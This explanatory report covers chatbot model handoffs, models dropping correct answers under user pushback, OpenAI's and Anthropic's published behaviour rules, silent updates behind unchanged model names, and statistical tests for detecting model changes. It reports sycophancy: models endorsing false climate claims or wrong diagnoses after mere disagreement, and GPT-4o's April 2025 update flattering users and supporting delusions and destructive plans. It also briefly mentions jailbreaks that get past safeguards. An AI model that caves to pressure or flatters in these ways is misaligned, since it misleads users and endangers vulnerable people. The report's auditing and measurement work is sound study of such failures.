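Models can also get their own names wrong. A model learns its name from its training or system prompt, and either can mislead it. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included so many of ChatGPT's replies. A developer could cause the same mistake by copying a system prompt from one model to another without changing the name.

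In September 2025, OpenAI's Nick Turley said that ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked. OpenAI can make such answers fairly reliable by giving each model its correct name in the system prompt. It doesn't seem to have published any figures on how often the answers are right, and outsiders can't easily check them without the router's logs.

Even a correct answer could mislead the user because of how the safety routing works. Suppose someone using GPT-4o writes about a painful breakup, and the router sends that message to a version of GPT-5. The reply sounds different, so they ask, "Which model are you?" That question isn't emotional, so the router may send it to GPT-4o, which can truthfully answer "GPT-4o". The user will probably conclude that GPT-4o also wrote the earlier reply. The model answering the question may have no way of knowing which model wrote that reply, which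 is what the user needs to know. A label on each reply avoids this problem because it comes from the system that chose the model.

A user or developer can sometimes edit an earlier assistant turn or make one up. If a model treated every such turn as genuine, a customer could write a refund promise into the transcript and then ask the shop to honor it.

The refund reply can say "we", which acknowledges the mistake without requiring the model to guess who made it. If the shop's records confirm that turn 2 is genuine, the shop did promise a refund, whichever model wrote the words. In a general chatbot, "the earlier answer in this chat was wrong" works about as well.

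### Correcting a mistake or giving in to the user

Models also change their answers for bad reasons, most often because the user objects. In the refund case, the new model changed the answer because it had read the policy. If the customer then writes, "That's wrong, I used to work in retail," the model has learned nothing new about the policy and shouldn't change its answer. If the customer instead quotes an exception for faulty headphones, the model should check whether the exception applies.

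At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented an experiment on this kind of pressure. The researchers took climate science questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model abandoned some of its answers, and some models endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

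About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first objection. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all the models' correct answers. A model that can't look things up has some excuse for believing a convincing fake study, but these models mostly changed their answers after a user had merely disagreed.

The report gives no results for individual models in this experiment. Illingworth (2026) ran a small version on three products in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the products changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations per product are too few to rank them, but if models differ this much,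 a handoff could change how firmly a chatbot defends a correct answer.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested whether models change their answers selectively. They gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions but revealed the options gradually. Each model first chose between two options. The researchers then offered another option, without arguing for it, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

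When the model started with the correct answer, every later suggestion was wrong, so it should always have kept its answer. On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the 17 models averaged 57.4% accuracy when they saw all the options at once, but they chose the correct answer and kept it through all the suggestions only 41.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 barely dropped, from 90.5% to 89.8%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 73.6% to 56.3%.

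A model that never changes its answer would do well on that test, but it would also keep its wrong answers. Guo and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the first choice was between a wrong diagnosis and "none of the above". If the model correctly chose "none of the above", they then offered either the correct diagnosis or another wrong one. The table shows how often four of the models switched, on MedQA and on a harder set of real cases from medical journals.

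| Model | MedQA, correct suggestion | MedQA, wrong suggestion | Journal cases, correct suggestion | Journal cases, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 4.2% | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 15.4% | 94.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.7% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |

The first three models accepted correct suggestions about equally often, so a test with only correct suggestions would have made them look equally good. But on the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, and GPT-5.2 accepted a fifth. Qwen3 32B switched about half the time whatever the suggestion. Guo and colleagues suspect that models that switch this way are trying to agree with the user, but Qwen's figures fit random guessing just as well.

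Models were worse at maintaining that none of the options was right. When the researchers kept suggesting wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 kept answering "none of the above" to the end on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of the journal cases. Guo and colleagues also report how far each model fell from its baseline on this test, but those drops are hard to interpret because their table uses the same baseline figures as for ordinary accuracy. The final rates are still worrying, because a user who keeps suggesting causes may well get the assistant to accept a wrong one, even after the first model has answered that it can't identify the problem.

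The models had to answer directly, and the suggestions came without reasons, so a model that can reason first or look things up might do better. Each model was also defending its own answers, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model gives up an inherited answer more easily. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it might when the answer conflicts with its own view, and giving up the answer could then be the right thing to do.

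Other people's opinions can be legitimate evidence. *ROUNDS* (2026) describes tests in which models made a diagnosis after several turns of clinical findings and then read the views of five clinicians. Accuracy rose as more of the five supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same. The models were using real information, since five doctors who agree are probably more reliable than one. But a single wrong opinion could make a model drop a correct diagnosis without any new clinical findings. Models that did so more often gave a wrong answer than said they were unsure.

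A test of handoffs should therefore measure both how often the new model corrects an earlier answer that was wrong and how often it abandons one that was right. A model could score well on consistency alone by keeping every earlier answer, or on corrections alone by changing every one.

### What the companies' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. Neither description seems to have a rule for when one model inherits another's mistake, but some of their general rules apply.

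On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organized around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Silent conformity in the refund case would violate this value, because the model knows the policy and hides it. Silent contradiction is harder to judge, because a model can be truthful about the policy without mentioning what the assistant said three turns earlier.

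Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warnings against models that optimize for immediate approval or privately decide what someone really wants. An assistant that confirms a refund just to keep the customer happy is optimizing for immediate approval. OpenAI wants the model to give people relevant information and let them reach their own decision. This favors correcting earlier answers openly, since a customer can't decide what to do about a broken promise if the assistant doesn't mention it.

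In the Spec, OpenAI also tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless the task has explicitly been set up otherwise. But it has moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted that change, though an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no practical difference.

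A new subsection explains how models should use context, such as earlier conversations and memories, to understand what people intend and prefer. It doesn't settle how far a model should trust the assistant's own earlier answers. In the earlier, October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), assistant messages have no authority as instructions, and Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 update. An earlier promise is therefore not a command that the new model has to obey. But that rule is about whose instructions the model should follow, and it leaves open what the customer is entitled to expect.

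Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". This may matter here because the name covers many OpenAI models, so one could read the rules as treating a mistake by GPT-6 Sol and a correction by GPT-6 Astra as the work of one GPT. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it intends this.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on character and less on rules of action. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid creating false impressions, even through true statements or selective framing. This seems to rule out silently contradicting an earlier answer as well as silently conforming to it. Anthropic also asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, and never to assume that a source of information is completely secure. Since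 the transcript is one such source, Claude has a reason to check a surprising promise in it before acting on it.

The constitution doesn't seem to settle whether a mistake by an older Claude model counts as Claude's own. It does allow a business, such as a shop, to give its assistant another name and not reveal which company's model it uses, although Claude should never directly deny being Claude. The shop's assistant therefore may not be free to explain that a different model wrote turn 2, but it can still correct the promise.

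Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own tests of compliance with the Spec. These scores cover the Spec as a whole, so they don't show how often a model openly corrects an earlier mistake.

### One accountable assistant or several models

There are good arguments for treating the models in a conversation as a single assistant that is responsible for every answer. The company chooses the models and decides when to switch between them, and the customer usually has no say. If each model could disown the previous model's answers, a company could use a promise to make a sale and then drop it when it had to pay. A single assistant is also simpler for the customer, who can make one complaint to one company. This approach also doesn't require models to know which of them wrote each answer, which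 they often don't.

One reason to treat the models as separate is that they can disagree because one is weaker, has different safeguards or lacks the other's reasoning, and the user may need to know that. In a security review, for example, an engineer who learns that the fallback model wrote the last four fixes might check those four again. An assistant that always says "I" hides this information. It may also be less biased toward agreeing with an earlier answer if it can treat that answer as another model's work. This benefit is still mostly hypothetical, because Ganz and colleagues found only a small improvement, possibly due to chance, when they told Opus that another model had done the earlier work.

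These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because being responsible for an answer is different from having written it. A hospital is responsible for its patients' care even when the doctors change at the end of a shift, but it still records which doctor wrote each note. Similarly, the company can be responsible for every turn while the interface and the logs show which model wrote it. The model can then say that the earlier answer was wrong and explain why, and mention the change of model only when the system has told it about the change and the user has a reason to check the other model's work.

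The main objection is that many users won't look at the labels. Someone who reads only the text might never learn that a weaker model has taken over, and a voice assistant has nowhere to put a label. In those cases the assistant should announce the switch when it happens, using information from the serving system. That would be more useful than waiting until the new model finds a mistake, because by then the customer may already have mailed the headphones.

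## How have models changed while keeping the same name?

Companies have changed the weights, system prompts, default settings and servers behind a model's name without changing the name. They usually announce deliberate changes, but the worst known cases were unintended side effects and faults, which users often noticed before the company understood them. Researchers have also found that model snapshots meant to stay fixed behave differently months later, and nobody has explained why.

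### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. The researchers could compare the versions directly because OpenAI offered them as separate snapshots in its API.

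The table shows seven of the tasks. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| Task | What the figure counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change for GPT-3.5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Counting happy numbers in a range | Correct counts | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
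| Writing code | Replies that pass the tests unedited | 52% | 10% | −20 |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers, which are undesirable here | 21% | 5% | +6 |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | +2 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% | about −9 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 points.

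The results were too mixed to support a single verdict on whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, a question raised in headlines. GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) to the sensitive questions, it answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

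An overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version must have corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

Many of the differences came from changes in how GPT-4 followed instructions. When the researchers told it to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but kept capitalizing the answer. A person would hardly notice, but software looking for the exact text would fail almost every time.

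### Lost ability or changed behavior

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the study's first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in its prime-number test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites.

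They also objected to the code test. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat app display it properly but stop it from running until they are removed. The researchers counted these replies as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues addressed both points in a revised version, the source of the table's figures. Once they removed the extra text, GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The June version was therefore better at programming, although software that ran its replies unedited would have failed far more often than with the March version.

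The prime test is harder to interpret. On the revised test, which included 500 composite numbers, the March model still scored 84%, while the June model scored about what it would have gotten by calling every number composite. Chen and colleagues chose their composite numbers differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose at random from a range in which about four in five composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model usually wrote out its steps, as the prompt asked, so it could identify these easy cases. The June model gave only an answer despite that instruction, and the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

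Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They argued that models get their capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, and that companies mostly adjust behavior in the cheaper fine-tuning that follows. Behavior is therefore likely to change much more often than capability. The two stages are less distinct today because companies also use later training to improve reasoning.

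The distinction is still useful because a developer can test it. If a new prompt or minor clean-up of the output restores the old performance, the model's behavior changed, and if nothing reasonable does, the model has probably lost some ability. By that test, the code result was a change in behavior, but the prime result is uncertain because the researchers didn't look for a prompt that would get the June version to write out its steps.

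The Wikipedia result shows that an improvement can be misleading too. In at least one case, the March version of GPT-4 had found the right answer but hadn't written it in the format the software required, so the software returned an error. Some of the jump from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore reflect better formatting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its release notes that the model would be better at science and math problems and at choosing what to save to memory, and that "subtle changes to the way it responds" would make it more proactive.

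Users found that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions and destructive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

The cause was new training in which OpenAI gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People may enjoy a flattering reply when they read it and regret relying on it later, but an immediate rating captures only the enjoyment. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

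OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users both had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it also measured whether people liked the replies at the time.

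OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28. The next day, Sam Altman said that free users already had the older version again and that paying users would get it later that day. Willison (2025) noted from OpenAI's longer account that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, which means at least six versions had shared the name.

OpenAI handled a smaller case better a few weeks later, when it replaced the snapshot behind o4-mini, a reasoning model, to improve the length of its replies. Automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and OpenAI withdrew the new snapshot within a week. As with GPT-4o, the update changed something it wasn't meant to, but this time OpenAI was already measuring it.

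### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. None of them involved new weights. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages tended to go to the same kind of server, so the same people were often affected again.

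The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the software that picks the next token, which sometimes excluded the most probable one.

Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different types of hardware. Its evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine.

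The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 followed a similar course. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, nine days before Anthropic explained them. The problems had three causes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write less.

Anthropic had lowered the default to medium effort after tests in which medium effort made the model much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back to high effort. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. But many people complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

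An idle session loses its prompt cache, so Anthropic tried to make the user's next request cheaper by deleting old reasoning once. Because of the bug, the software repeated the deletion at every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through a series of tool calls, the software also deleted the reasoning behind the current task. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage limits ran out faster than expected.

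Several code reviews and automated tests failed to catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to reveal it because they rarely leave a session idle for an hour. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. It later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

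The new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the system prompt at a time. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not the cause.

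### Announced updates in 2026

Most changes under an unchanged name are less dramatic. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more measured tone. On March 16, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to remove teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The May 28 update to GPT-5.5 Instant also removed canvas, a separate editing window, from that model and GPT-5.5 Thinking, so some users lost a feature as well as a familiar style. On October 16, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro would respond faster, use tools better and divide a task among several agents, but didn't say whether the weights had changed.

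These announcements don't include test results, so users can't tell how large the changes are or whether anything else changed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to say exactly how GPT-4o's responses had changed but was still researching how to measure and communicate this. That November, when it updated GPT-4o mini, it reported only that the model had been updated and for which users. The 2026 notes are more specific about style, but the three about the Instant models don't mention any effect on refusals.

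Other companies do this too. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight publish release notes, but fewer than half document how the behavior of existing versions changes, and only two point out changes that matter for safety. They also traced the API name "deepseek-chat", which stayed the same through ten releases documented in DeepSeek's release notes over nineteen months. Developers who didn't read the notes could not have told from the name that the model had changed.

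### Studies that follow one name over time

*ChatLog* (2023), an early project that tested ChatGPT repeatedly, found that the model's scores changed in steps. Its reading comprehension score fell from 58.1% to 48.2% between March and April 2023. Performance was then fairly stable until a second shift between June and July, when its score for recognizing emotions rose from 24.9% to 28.9%. That score was back to 25.1% by September. These changes were more abrupt than the word "drift" suggests, and are what one would expect if OpenAI occasionally replaced the model.

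*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. In each of 14 scenarios, a simulated user talked to a chatbot for 20 turns about conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. In August 2025, the model behind the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o, tested on the same two occasions, stayed about the same, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the reversal.

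On October 3, OpenAI announced an update meant to help GPT-5 Instant recognize and support people in distress. The update may well have caused this change, because the API name is supposed to point to the same model in ChatGPT, although the announcement mentioned only ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues present the change as an example of how little outsiders know about model updates. If the October 3 update was the cause, the change was public but hard to connect to the API name.

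A model can also behave differently through the API than in the app. In the same study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. A researcher who tracks only the API could miss a change in the app, or report one that the app's users never experienced.

Differences in a dated snapshot are more surprising than differences in an alias, which is supposed to change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini tested the snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" in September 2025 and again a year later, with identical prompts and 5,400 calls each time.

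In 2025, the model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders. By September 2026, the gap was about €13,000, and a clear advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the measurements five weeks later, the results were almost the same, so the difference over the year is probably not ordinary variation.

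The evidence is incomplete because in 2025 the software didn't record which model the API reported using. Even with a complete record, readers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had changed the serving system or the weights. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the same model's output.

Facchini also tested five other names twice, five weeks apart. The results were mixed:

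- DeepSeek-V4 and Mistral Large, like GPT-4.1, showed no clear change.
- Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities increased from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell by half, but it had also shifted during a single day's test, so Facchini attributes this to instability.
- Google had started sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it announced in its changelog. The second test therefore used the newer model.

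The most extreme result for a dated snapshot is also the least convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. But eight zeros could also mean that part of the experiment had stopped working, and an update that changed GPT-4o's behavior this much would probably have caused trouble for many other developers.

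Small differences over time often have causes other than a change in the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots for 25 days. All of them differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. The researchers think the most likely reason for this apparent drift is that they changed the order of the questions each day. Even after 25 days, most of the models' ratings of presidential actions were closer to their own earlier ratings than to another model's ratings on the same day.

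Some models also answer much less consistently than others. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the same questions about moral dilemmas after a few days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. If 10% of a model's answers changed, that would suggest a real change in Sonnet 4.5 but would be normal for Luna. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticizes several earlier drift studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, for not stating how small a change they could detect.

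### Causes, and when users found out

The table sorts the main cases by cause.

| Case | Cause | When the company told users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 25, 2025 | New weights | The same day, but without mentioning flattery |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | New weights | Within a week, when OpenAI withdrew the update |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 28, 2026 | New version | The same day |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, January 22, 2026 | New system prompt | The same day |
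| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | New system prompt | A week later, after removing the instruction |
| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | New default setting | At the time, in the product |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking at Extended, January 10, 2026 | Setting changed by accident | 25 days later, with the fix |
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | Serving fault | In September 2025 |
| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | Bug in the product | Four weeks later, after the fix |
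| GPT-4.1 snapshot, 2025 to 2026 | Unknown | No explanation so far |

How promptly users hear about a change seems to depend more on whether the company intended it than on what caused it. OpenAI announced new weights and a new system prompt on the day they took effect, but users learned of accidental changes only after someone had found and fixed them. The main exceptions are Anthropic's deliberate instruction to write less and a safeguard in Fable 5 that the company at first hid.

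Announcing updates promptly is of limited help, because companies can't warn people about side effects they haven't noticed. Someone who read the GPT-4o notes on April 25 would have expected a more proactive assistant, not one that endorsed bad ideas. But the notes gave a date, so people who noticed odd behavior that weekend could connect it to an update. Claude Code users in early April had no dated notice to help them trace the bug.

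### Complaints without a known cause

Users have also reported declines that nobody could confirm. In the months before the 2023 study, many people were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and a popular rumor was that OpenAI had weakened it to save computing power. OpenAI denied this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they couldn't rule the rumor out, but that the study wasn't evidence for it, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it.

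Skeptics thought people were just noticing more of GPT-4's limitations as they used it more. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that a change in behavior might have broken prompts people had carefully worked out, which can feel much like a loss of ability.

Chance alone will also produce some complaints. Suppose a model fails one request in ten and never changes. If a million people each send it ten requests, about 1,600 will see at least five failures. Those people have good reason to think something is wrong, and they are more likely to post about it than people whose requests went normally.

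But a company's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the Claude Code problems at first. If it had stopped looking then, the complaints might now seem as unfounded as the 2023 rumor. Companies tend to publish detailed accounts only when they find a fault, so we can't tell from the public record how often such complaints are right.

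## How can an outsider tell that the model has changed?

An outsider can detect a change by sending a service the same prompts many times and comparing the replies with earlier ones, or with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Some tests can run every hour for less than a dollar a year and detect changes far too small for a user to notice. But they can't show why the replies differ or that the model got worse, and they miss any switch that happens only on topics the tester doesn't raise.

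### Comparing two sets of replies

Testers look for a change with a two-sample test. They collect one set of replies from a reference and another from the live service, then check whether both could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible replies with the same frequencies. Checking for identical replies doesn't work, even at temperature zero. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared two open models on commercial services with copies they ran themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly.

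The right reference depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether a service has changed over time, the tester compares its replies with ones saved earlier. To check a company that offers Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download, the tester can run Llama themselves and compare the replies. To check a reseller of Claude, they can compare its replies with those from Anthropic's own API.

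A test raises a false alarm when it reports a difference that doesn't exist. Testers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, usually 5% or 1%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, reporting a change after at least three refusals in ten tries gives a false-alarm rate of 7% and a power of 62%. Requiring at least four refusals lowers the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but it also lowers power to 35%. Improving both requires more replies or more informative ones.

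### Comparing whole replies

Counting refusals can only reveal a change in how often a model refuses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the text of the replies, to catch companies that quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. A quantized model costs less to run but writes slightly different text.

The tester sends each prompt several times to both the reference and the service. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two have the same token or character. It averages these counts and computes a distance:

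distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two replies from the service, but a reply from the reference and one from the service match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If the models were identical, it would be close to 0. To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the program mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the test reports a difference.

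Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts that asked models to continue snippets of Wikipedia, collecting about ten replies to each. The test had a median power of 77% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Its power was much lower against the mildest quantization, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test detected every swap of one model for another except among the Llama models, where it had about 75% power against some closely related models.

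In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine companies, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could affect the replies. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, though Gao and colleagues say they didn't share the research with the company before making it public.

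### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times could alert a dishonest provider, which could then use the real model for the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends 100 prompts to the service, once each.
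2. A trusted copy of the model, on the tester's own computer, answers each prompt 100 times.
3. A program scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the trusted copy. A token that the copy considers the most likely one scores lowest, and tokens further down its list score higher.
4. For each prompt, the program finds where the service's reply falls among the 100 local ones, as a percentile.

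If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local replies, so about ten of the 100 percentiles should fall in each tenth of the range. If another model wrote the replies, the percentiles tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven they are.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a quantized model answered from 0% to 100% and averaged their test's power over that range. For three small models quantized to 4 bits, the average was between 39% and 64%, higher in each case than with Gao and colleagues' method. For 8-bit versions, neither method averaged more than 16%. Zhu and colleagues' test did best, averaging 86% to 90%, when the provider had added a hidden system prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

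In a trial on live services, a harmless difference misled one test. Gao and colleagues' method flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted all the other characters by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the method flagged the service 21% of the time. The ranking test had flagged it 19% of the time without any correction.

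This method works for open models but not for Claude or the GPT models behind ChatGPT, because the tester needs a local copy of the model to score the replies.

### One token and its probabilities

Some APIs return not only each token but also the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely candidates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed that these numbers reveal a change with far fewer requests than text does. Their test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. Rounding makes these vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

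S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The table shows an invented example with two tokens and four requests in each period.

| Token | Four requests before | Mean | Four requests after | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.63, −0.61, −0.64 | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| "Hi" | −1.20, −1.17, −1.21, −1.18 | −1.19 | −1.05, −1.02, −1.04, −1.01 | −1.03 | 0.16 |

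Here S = (0.11 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.135. There are 70 ways to divide the eight requests into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same one with the groups swapped give an S this large. Chance would therefore produce such a result in 2 of 70 cases, about 3%, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would report a change.

In this example, the probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 60% to 54%. A tester who saw only the text would need roughly 1,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

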